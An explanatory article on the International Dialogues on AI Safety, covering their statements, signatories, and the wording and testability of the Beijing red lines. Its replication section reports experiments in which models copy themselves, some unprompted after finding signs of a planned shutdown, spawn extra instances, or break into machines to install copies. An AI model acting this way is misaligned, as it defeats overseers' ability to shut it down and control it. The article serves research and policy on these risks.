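# Consensus statements from Chinese and Western scientists on AI red lines

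## The five dialogues and the people who signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which scientists from China, North America and Europe discuss the worst dangers of artificial intelligence and sign a joint statement. There have been five since October 2023. Four computer scientists founded the series. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). The dialogues' best-known statement, from Beijing in March 2024, lists red lines, which are limits on what an AI system may do or be able to do. They are meant to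 hold everywhere, whatever the benefit of crossing them.

The Safe AI Forum, a small US-registered non-profit, runs the series. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded it in 2023 as a project inside FAR.AI, a research non-profit. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), FAR.AI's announcement, shows that the Forum was independent by May 2025, though FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on its board. According to IDAIS, the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs.

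Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A principal is the person or organisation on whose instructions a system acts. Misuse is harm that a principal causes on purpose with a system that obeys, as when a gang has a model write the code for an attack on a hospital. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system, and it no longer answers to any principal.

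### From Ditchley Park to London

| Meeting | Date and place | Hosts | What the statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023, Ditchley Park | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | The idea of red lines that trigger a shutdown, with no list yet |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024, Aman Summer Palace | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | The list of red lines |
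| Venice | 5–8 September 2024, Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Proposals for enforcing the list |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | The judgement that some existing systems already work against human control |
| London | 17–19 April 2026, Royal Society (text published in May) | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | A warning about AI-enabled attacks by people outside government, expected within a year |

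Tsinghua AIR (2023) reported that more than 20 people attended the first meeting, held at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, but only some of them signed the statement. The organisers released it at the end of the month, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Noema's article *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* places the first dialogue at Bletchley rather than Ditchley.

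The signatories asked governments to register every model above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and to keep the capacity to shut down any system that crosses a red line, along with all its copies. They did not define the red lines. They asked the leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. In *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre, CHAI, Bengio called on developers to demonstrate safety before training and deployment, and Russell added that "if they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems."

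One sentence in the Ditchley text describes a risk that involves neither misuse nor escape from control: "Even aligned AI systems could destabilize or disempower existing institutions." The signatories use "aligned" for systems that follow their designer's intent as well as appropriate norms and values, so the sentence is about AI that has not failed technically.

The Beijing meeting five months later produced the list of red lines, which covers copying and self-improvement without human approval, power seeking, deception, help with weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* puts loss of control in the preamble, beside misuse, as a danger that grows as machines approach human intelligence. The red lines are a means of preventing that danger, and loss of control is not one of them, though it is often described that way.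 The signatories called the list "non-exhaustive" and promised to build on it at later meetings.

A red line has to be something an inspector could look for in a particular system, such as an unapproved copy. Loss of control is a relation between people and machines, and by the time anyone could confirm it, switching the system off might no longer be possible. A red line can also be crossed without any loss of control, as when engineers find an unapproved copy on a server and delete it.

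In Venice the participants discussed how to enforce the list. They proposed international agreements for emergencies, safety cases (structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use) before developers deploy models above set thresholds, and research into ways for states to check one another's claims. FAR.AI sets these out in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The text is titled *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A public good is something everyone benefits from whether or not they paid for it, so it tends to be underfunded. The Ditchley signatories had already used the phrase, and the Venice signatories went further by asking for institutions.

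Earlier signatories had mostly placed the danger in the future, but those in Shanghai wrote that some existing systems are already both able and inclined to work against the measures their developers use to keep them safe and under control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation, cited this shift as a sign of greater urgency. Concordia has a stake in the statement, since its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed it. The signatories also asked for red lines that outsiders can verify and for research into systems that are safe by design.

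The London dialogue returned to the subject of misuse. The participants warned that people outside government with very little capacity of their own would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate the response. Their statement mentions loss of control only once, near the end, as a future risk, and does not use the phrase "red lines". The founders chose a narrower topic for this meeting, so the omission does not show that they have abandoned the red lines.

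Each text exists in English and Chinese, and the two versions do not always match. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints both versions of the London statement. The English version puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The proposals don't depend on those figures, but the mismatch is a reason to check the Chinese before basing an argument on one English word.

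### Who signed

The counts below cover only the first four statements, because Tsinghua's written accounts of London name only the four founders as signatories. The Shanghai list comes from a copy of the IDAIS website. Each person counts once, under their employer's country rather than their nationality, and under the job listed first. People at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute who also teach at Tsinghua, including Yao, count as university staff.

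| | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | 19 | 24 | 33 | 32 |
| China | 4 | 13 | 12 | 15 |
| United States | 6 | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| Canada | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Singapore | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Country not listed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **By employer** | | | | |
| University | 12 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
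| Company | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| State-linked institute or public body | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Non-profit or think tank | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Former official | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Employer not listed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The Venice figure could be off by two because IDAIS marks Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song as signatories on its participants page, but neither name appears in the copied list under the statement. Several people could also go in another row. Kwok-Yan Lam, for example, heads Singapore's AI Safety Institute and is a professor at Nanyang Technological University.

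People from universities are the largest group of signatories at every dialogue. The Chinese share rose from about a fifth at Ditchley to just over half in Beijing, and was a little under half in Shanghai. The makeup of the lists depends partly on who hosted. Three people from the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute with government backing, signed in Beijing. The president of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, signed there, and two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory signed in Shanghai. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, was a prominent participant in the Shanghai meeting but is not on its list, because the lists include only people who signed.

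Some of the signatories are politically influential, especially in China. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI, both signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute that advises on policy and helps to set technical standards, signed in Shanghai. The best-known Western signatory to join after Ditchley is Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, a winner of both the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, who also signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed in Venice.

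Fewer people from companies signed, and in Beijing they were all Chinese: Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI; and the investor Edward Tian. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, signed in Venice and Shanghai. He is the only employee of a leading Western AI developer on the four lists, which include nobody from OpenAI, Google or Meta.

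The totals also include people a reader might not count as senior scientists. Four of the 33 Venice signatories worked for the Safe AI Forum itself, and a fifth, Gleave, was from FAR.AI, its parent organisation at the time. One regular signatory, Chen Xin, is a doctoral student in Zurich. The agreement among the senior figures is still real, but "33 scientists agreed" would overstate it.

Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang have signed most often. All four signed the London text, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), a notice from Yao's institute. That means Bengio, Yao and Russell have signed all five statements, as has Zhang if the disputed Venice signature counts. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who moved from Toronto to Johns Hopkins University during this period, signed the first four, as did Gleave and Heide.

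### Talking without a mandate

Diplomats call this kind of meeting Track II, in which respected people who hold no government office talk across a political divide and their governments are free to ignore the result. The classic precedent is the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scholars warned of nuclear war. It led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met for decades. Noema compares the Venice meeting with the manifesto. Such groups can agree on shared terms and try out proposals that no ministry would yet make in its own name. They cannot bind a state or a company, inspect a laboratory, or punish anyone who breaks a promise.

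The scientists can present a finished text to people with power, and they have done so at three of the five IDAIS meetings. On the second day in Beijing, they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that officials "expressed enthusiasm", but did not name them. The scientists also presented their text to policymakers in Venice, including former heads of state, and to senior Chinese officials and technology executives in Shanghai. No such session was reported at Ditchley or London, although the Ditchley statement was released in time to reach governments before they met at Bletchley.

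The effect of such meetings is hard to establish. After Venice, Zhang, a founder of the series, said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference in writing policy, but he gave no example. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a more independent source, makes a weaker claim in its account of how China came to set up its own AI safety body. It argues that the presence of senior Chinese scientists in international forums helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China. It singles out the Bletchley summit and a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but IDAIS could plausibly have the same effect.

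Bengio also chairs the official *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose front matter lists Yao, Zhang and Russell. Governments commissioned the series at Bletchley, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The report summarises evidence, whereas the IDAIS signatories, whom no government appointed, are free to say what governments should forbid. Beijing and Washington have also had their own AI dialogue since May 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter, which reported it in the month the London text came out.

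## How the Beijing red lines are worded

Red lines are stricter than most other rules about AI. A post on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, defines them as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on behaviours and uses too dangerous to permit. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Russell and eight co-authors list three features of a good red line: an inspector can measure the behaviour, violations are obviously unacceptable, and the rule holds across countries and over time.

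A principle is looser than a red line, which a given system should either have crossed or not. The Ditchley signatories wrote that advanced systems must fit "appropriate norms and values", which a system can do to a greater or lesser degree. Two governments can both endorse that sentence and still disagree about whether any given system complies with it.

The safety policies that AI companies write for themselves come closer. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists their usual parts: ability thresholds that would pose severe risk, security for the model's weights (its trained parameters), safeguards on its use, and conditions for halting deployment. A company that reaches a threshold has to add protection and may then continue. The company also sets the threshold, judges whether a model has reached it, and can rewrite the policy. METR notes that there is no agreement on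 what level of risk is acceptable.

An early-warning threshold is a measured level of ability that lies short of a red line. For example, if the red line is the ability to carry out a damaging cyberattack alone, the threshold might be solving a set share of professional hacking puzzles in a closed test. In the Venice text that IDAIS published, the signatories proposed limited testing for models below such thresholds and stricter proof of safety for those above. Above the threshold, states could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case before training or deployment goes further. The gap between threshold and red line matters because, as the signatories admitted, tests give only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. In remarks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which Concordia AI published, Tse had already asked governments to define the red lines, test continuously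 for early signs of approaching them, and agree in advance on the response.

### From a penalty without a list to a list without a penalty

At Ditchley in 2023, the signatories agreed that if an AI system crossed a red line, it and all its copies should be shut down, but they had not yet decided where the lines were. Developers would also have to show, during training and before deployment, that their most advanced systems would not cross the lines. CHAI released the text in English and Chinese, and the Chinese is firmer on this point. In the English version, developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that a system is safe, while in the Chinese they must prove it to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds more like a licence.

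The Beijing signatories listed the red lines and asked for registration of powerful models and for ways to stop dangerous ones from spreading. They did not include a shutdown rule or say what else should happen to a system that had already crossed a line. The table gives the core of each line as IDAIS published it.

| Red line | Core wording | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | An ability |
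| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | Conduct |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" | Help given to people |
| Cyberattacks | "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | An ability |
| Deception | "able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines | An ability |

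All five red lines are rules about how AI systems behave. Russell and his co-authors distinguish such rules from bans on uses, which restrict what people may do with AI and which governments mostly enforce by punishing offenders afterwards. A rule about a system's behaviour has to hold even when a user with a legitimate purpose asks the system to break it.

### What each wording asks of a tester

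A system can have an ability it has never used, so testers have to find out the most it can do and cannot rely on its good behaviour. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a typical test of hacking ability. The researchers gave each model a computer loaded with security tools, unrestricted internet access and forty professional-level puzzles from hacking competitions, each solved by retrieving a hidden string of text. Solving a puzzle proves that the model has the skill, but failing proves much less, since the model may have lacked the right tools or may have underperformed on purpose. The laboratory ran a separate test for deliberate underperformance, which is called sandbagging.

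A red line on conduct allows a capable system as long as it never acts in the forbidden way, which is hard to establish. If a tester gives a model 10,000 independent chances to acquire extra resources and it takes none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. For a model that meets a million such chances a day, that is up to 300 violations daily. The estimate also assumes that the trials resemble real use. The OECD post also objects to relying on error rates at all, because people deliberately search for prompts that break a model's safeguards, so failures do not occur at random.

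To measure how much a model helps people, a tester has to compare people who have it with people who don't. Suppose 200 volunteers with no training in biology plan a difficult laboratory procedure, half with only a search engine and half with the model as well. If 5 in the first group and 10 in the second produce a workable plan, the model has doubled the success rate, or raised it by five percentage points. Whether that is a "substantial" increase depends on which figure the tester reports and on who the volunteers were, since the same model might not help a professor of virology at all.

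Summaries of the list tend to lose these differences. When Noema printed the Venice statement, it described the Beijing lines as a ban on developing systems that "can autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators". This treats power seeking as an ability too, whereas the Beijing wording rules out only systems that actually seek power. Noema's wording would rule out most advanced agents, because almost any system able to plan and act could seek power in some form.

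### Weapons of mass destruction

Under the weapons red line, AI systems should not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention". The conventions are treaties among states, and an AI system cannot be party to one, so the second clause is best read as meaning that AI should not help anyone do what the treaties forbid.

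On that reading, the red line covers biological and chemical weapons more broadly than nuclear ones. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing, acquiring and stockpiling biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the same activities for chemical weapons, as well as their use. A model that helped someone grow a known pathogen for an attack would therefore cross the line, even if it designed nothing. The signatories named no treaty for nuclear weapons, so only help with "design" counts. Help with smuggling or enriching uranium falls outside the literal wording.

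The word "actors" has no qualifier, so it covers national weapons laboratories as well as terrorist cells. This adds little for biological and chemical weapons, which the United States, China and nearly every other state have already renounced, but it matters for nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and does not forbid them to design new warheads. If a weapons laboratory in either country used AI to design a better warhead, it would break no treaty, but on a plain reading the AI system would cross the Beijing red line.

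It is doubtful that the signatories meant this. At Ditchley they had written about terrorists, and later versions by other groups usually specify whom AI must not help. In the World Economic Forum article, which Russell co-wrote, AI must not help "malicious actors" develop such weapons, and in the OECD post it must refuse an "unauthorized user". Both phrases leave room for a government to authorise its own use. The World Economic Forum list may also exempt lawful military systems from its rule against physical attacks on people. The Beijing list has no exemptions, which makes it stricter, perhaps by accident.

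In practice, most testing checks whether a model helps amateurs. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the worrying case as a model that significantly helps non-experts create biological threats, compared with the other resources they could use. This is a reasonable priority, since there are far more amateurs than experts and a model can add more to what amateurs know. But a model could pass these tests and still speed up a state programme staffed by specialists.

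The comparison with "other resources" is also a problem because its result depends on the baseline. AI developers often estimate only the risk a model adds to some baseline, whereas engineers in other industries usually estimate the total risk that remains after precautions. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers use different baselines. If the baseline is the models already on the market, each new model may add only a little to the last, so none counts as a substantial increase.

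Russell and his co-authors concede that the line is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. Much of the advice on handling a pathogen is equally useful to a vaccine researcher and a poisoner.

### Cyberattacks

The cyberattack line is narrower than the weapons line in one respect, because it covers attacks that an AI system executes autonomously but not help given to a human hacker. Shanghai AI Lab tests for both separately. It uses "uplift" for a model that makes human attackers faster or lets less skilled people join in, and "autonomy" for a model that runs the whole attack, from scouting the target to the final damage. If a gang has a model write malicious code and then breaks into a hospital's network by hand, the model has not crossed the Beijing line, even if many patients suffer. Small groups could therefore gain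 the hacking powers of a state, the danger that the London signatories stressed in 2026, without any system crossing the line.

The cyberattack line is very broad in another respect. It concerns what a system can do, regardless of who owns it or why they want it. A military cyber command that built an agent to disable an enemy's power grid would cross it, and so would a security firm whose agent could break into a bank, even if the firm used it only on clients who had asked for the test. An agent that can find every weakness in a network before criminals do can probably also do serious damage there, so the line, read literally, forbids some of the best defensive tools.

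In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a large improvement in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software. The restriction shows that the company took the model's skills seriously, but it does not settle whether the model could carry out a damaging attack alone and so had crossed the line. Such an attack would require the model to find a flaw, exploit it and then move through a network to something valuable. In July 2025 none of the 18 models that Shanghai AI Lab tested had reached even its early-warning level for hacking. By February 2026 the laboratory had widened its tests to cover 32 environments meant to show whether AI can threaten real systems unaided, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026).

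Restricting access raises a question about the word "system". If it means the model itself, then a model with the forbidden ability crosses the line even when only trusted customers can use it. If it means the whole product, including filters and access controls, a developer could keep the same model within the line by adding strong safeguards. The second reading leaves more room for defensive work and is closer to how companies write their own policies. It fails for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, fine-tune them until the safeguards are gone. A tester would have to judge such a model by what it can do without safeguards.

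### The undefined words

The most common complaint about the Beijing list is that its important words have no agreed meaning. The signatories did not specify how much influence is "unduly" much, how large a loss is "serious", or whether theft of military secrets, which may cost nobody any money, counts as "equivalent harm". Two inspectors could agree on every fact about a system and still reach opposite verdicts. Other industries define their limits more precisely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

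In the statement, the signatories treat the red lines as broad categories to be made measurable later. They leave the list open to additions and call for ways to test for each line before crossing it becomes a real risk. Developers would have to show by experiment, numerical guarantee or mathematical proof that their systems will not cross the lines.

The OECD post describes how policymakers might do this. They first agree on which cases are clearly acceptable and which are clearly not, then work through the grey area between them until what remains is negligible. For "serious financial losses", an attack that costs one shopkeeper an afternoon's takings clearly falls short of the line, and an attack that stops a country's card payments for a week clearly crosses it. Regulators could settle the cases in between one by one, or simply choose a figure. This approach suits financial losses but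 not "unduly", which requires a judgment about whether an increase in power was proper as well as how big it was. The post's suggested replacement for the power-seeking line, an action that leaves the system with "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", drops "unduly" and adds "substantially".

The reply is fair as long as methods for measuring AI systems keep ahead of the systems themselves, but it is not clear that they have. Sixteen months after the Beijing statement, the Shanghai signatories were already warning about existing systems and still asking for red lines that outsiders could verify.

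### One attempt to measure them

The most developed Chinese attempt is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had suggested yellow and red lines a year earlier, before the Venice meeting. They were part of what he calls the 45-degree law, the principle that safety should improve in step with ability, like a diagonal on a graph of the two. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) defines the yellow line as an early-warning threshold, much as the Venice statement does.

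In the framework, a red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to it. Assessors place a model in a green, yellow or red zone by considering where people will run it, who or what might cause the harm, and what the model can do. A model in the green zone needs only routine monitoring, while one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until the risk has come down. This is milder than the Ditchley statement, under which the system and all its copies would be shut down permanently.

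The framework's first version covers seven areas of risk, which only partly match the Beijing list. Both include self-replication, uncontrolled AI research, deception and hacking, but the framework's hacking category also covers help to human attackers, and the laboratory names state-sponsored groups among the possible attackers. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons but omits nuclear weapons and power seeking, which is the hardest of the Beijing lines to test. It adds mass persuasion and collusion between AI systems.

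The framework's red lines are still vague. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes one of the biological ones, "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which is if anything broader than the Beijing wording, since it lacks even "substantially". The framework also prescribes tests, including WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which sets practical research questions. These tests have clear scores, but they measure what a model knows, while the red line is about what people can do with its help. Shanghai AI Lab faced this problem in 2025, when it could not rule out that most of its 18 models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risk. It said that any firmer claim would need detailed study of how an attack might unfold.

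The two organisations have since produced a second version. In November 2026, Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI), whose chief executive signed in Beijing, published a companion for open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues keep the red and yellow lines but set lower triggers for open models, because a company can monitor a closed model for abuse and withdraw it, but can do neither once it has published the weights. The same level of hacking skill might therefore be tolerable in a closed model but too much in an open one. The Ditchley shutdown rule also cannot work for a model whose weights are public, since nobody can find every copy.

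### A criticism from inside the group

Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who signed the Ditchley statement, criticizes the Beijing list for a different reason. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues call it "somewhat ad hoc". They accept that it was a first step, but they find no theory in it to explain why it has these five lines and no others, or to help anyone add a sixth.

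Their own theory divides a catastrophe caused by AI into three stages: something triggers a failure, the system starts to do harm, and the harm spreads until it threatens everyone. A red line should stop this process at one of these stages, even when the system's own values have failed. From this they derive four lines. AI must not get round human oversight. It must not help anyone carry out actions aimed at masses of people without their consent. It must not change the rules that infrastructure runs on unless human operators authorise it. And it must not independently research technologies that endanger humanity or bring it no clear benefit.

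Zeng and colleagues then map the Beijing red lines onto their own. They place deception and power seeking under oversight, cyberattacks under infrastructure, and replication and weapons under research. The weapons line fits badly because the Beijing signatories forbade helping humans make weapons, and a model that coaches a chemist is not doing independent research. Zeng and colleagues' line on mass action might cover that case instead, which would make their scheme less tidy than the mapping suggests. The new lines also leave terms undefined, and the paper lists "critical decisions" and the category of non-beneficial technologies as needing further definition.

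They say the line on mass action has no counterpart in the Beijing list. Their examples are mass surveillance, control and manipulation of whole populations, and one person gaining command of every self-driving car. In each, the AI does what its user wants. They allow an exception where society has approved the action, through democratic processes or each person's own consent, but leave open how to establish that approval.

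## Autonomous replication and self-improvement

The first red line in the IDAIS Beijing statement forbids any AI system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Researchers in Shanghai announced in 2024 that AI had crossed this line by copying itself. The leading companies already delegate much of their research to AI, with human approval.

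### What the words cover

A useful definition of self-replication has to require more than copying a model's weights to a disk, because a stored file does nothing. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), by Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University, counts a copy only if it is running, does everything the original does, and keeps working if someone switches the original off. By this definition, a coding agent that starts ten helpers on its developer's servers has not copied itself, since the helpers all stop if the developer stops the model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents by law, uses a wider definition that includes such helpers. The Beijing signatories did not specify which definition they meant.

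Without the clause about new systems, a model could train a successor with different weights and stay within the red line, because the successor would not be a copy. The clause does not cover weaker systems, so a model that builds a simple spam filter does not cross the line. It also does not cover a model that installs a smaller model somewhere it should not be, which matters for one of the experiments below.

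The phrase "improve itself" is looser. An AI system can get a better answer by thinking for longer, but it is no better the next time someone uses it. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement on a Chinese business news site, therefore sets two conditions: the change must last, and the improved system must take part in the next round of improvement. Systems already meet weak versions of these conditions. Some agents rewrite their own tools, notes and working procedures and keep the changes that help. One of them raised its score on a hard programming test from 60.0% to 85.6% without changing its underlying model. In another experiment, a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights and raised its score on unseen mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points. Smaller models either stayed the same or got worse.

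The phrase "without approval and assistance" can be read in two ways. Approval is permission, which a system can act without unless something, such as a locked account, stops it. Assistance is work the system cannot do for itself. On the looser reading, a system crosses the line only if it can replicate or improve itself with neither, so a system that still needs an engineer to set up a server does not cross it, even if it acts without permission. On the stricter reading, a system must need both, so one that could build its successor unaided crosses the line even if its owner has agreed. The stricter reading would forbid fully automated AI research, even if people approved it.

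The red line is about what a system can do, so under either reading, getting permission once does not show that the system complies. A tester would have to find out whether it could have gone ahead if permission had been refused.

### Why copying and improvement are on the list

An AI system that copies itself can make the Ditchley shutdown rule ineffective. Euronews (2026) reported of one of the experiments that shutting down a single infected computer is not enough if the AI has already made working copies elsewhere. Self-copying therefore also weakens shutdown as a remedy when a system crosses any other red line.

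Self-improvement could make AI harder to oversee. *Technical primer* (2026), from the government-run UK AI Security Institute, explains that more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. If this loop speeds up, new abilities could arrive faster than anyone can measure them, assess the risks or test safeguards. The larger the share of the work that AI does, the more each generation shapes the next, including any faults in it. The primer also lists reasons for doubt, since progress could slow down as well as speed up. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress had already outpaced several of the practices developers use to oversee their systems.

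### Experiments on copying

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and three colleagues at Fudan published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the means to operate a computer, told each to replicate itself, and did not intervene. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten attempts and Alibaba's in nine of ten, and neither ever refused. Both were well below the strongest models of the time. The researchers chose open-weight models because a closed model runs on its developer's servers, so any copy of the surrounding software would stop working when the developer turned the model off.

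The 2025 study expanded the test to 32 systems, again with ten attempts each, and 11 of them made at least one working copy. The success rate rose with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. In some runs, a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people planned to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. Pan signed the Shanghai statement four months later.

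People told most of these systems to copy themselves and gave them access to the machine where the copy would go. The access is a stronger objection to the results than the instruction, because a suitable computer is the main thing that an AI system acting alone would have to find. The instruction was a kind of approval, but nothing in the set-up would have stopped a system that lacked it. Ten attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate, but a single success is enough for a red line about ability.

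The UK AI Security Institute got a more cautious result with RepliBench, a test that breaks replication into separate tasks such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on the 11 tasks it tracked, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. The models did best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. The institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed at replicating in real conditions, and it saw none try to do so spontaneously.

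In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) compared the Fudan study with RepliBench and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest grade, because the two results conflicted. They conflict partly because the Fudan researchers tested whether a system can copy itself once it has a machine, while RepliBench also covers how it would get one. The grade is out of date, as it is based on models released up to mid-2025.

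A test from early 2026 came closer to ordinary working conditions. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory put 21 model variants in charge of an online service and told them to keep it available, without mentioning copying, while an automatic process kept shutting parts of it down. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that 18 of the 21 started extra instances of themselves in at least some runs. Only seven completed the task, which required setting up a separate service that the shutdowns couldn't reach, and the best did so in 70% of its runs. Others were ineffective and wasted resources, including a Google model that tried to go beyond three instances in 80% of its runs. The test ran inside one managed cluster of computers whose operators could have switched everything off, so it is better evidence of what systems do in pursuit of an approved goal than of whether they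 can escape.

The strongest evidence so far comes from Palisade Research, an American group. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) removed the help that earlier testers had given and made the systems break into the target computer before copying themselves. A run counted as a success if the copy answered questions by the end.

| Model | Runs | Refused | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
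|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight, copying itself** | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| **Closed, installing Qwen3.5-122B** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
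| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The 81% figure drew the most attention, but the Beijing wording does not cover what it measures. Claude Opus 4.6 did not copy itself, because it has no access to its own weights. It installed a weaker model from another company, which is neither an exact copy nor, on any natural reading, a system of similar ability. The figure does show how quickly the skills have improved, from 6% to 81% in nine months of releases. The smaller numbers in the upper half of the table do bear on the red line. After a single instruction, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model also went from copy to copy without help, across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

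Counting the runs it refused, GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 12 of 82 runs (15%), a much lower rate than when refusals are excluded. But the refusals were inconsistent, and anyone can train them out of an open-weight model.

### What a laboratory leaves out

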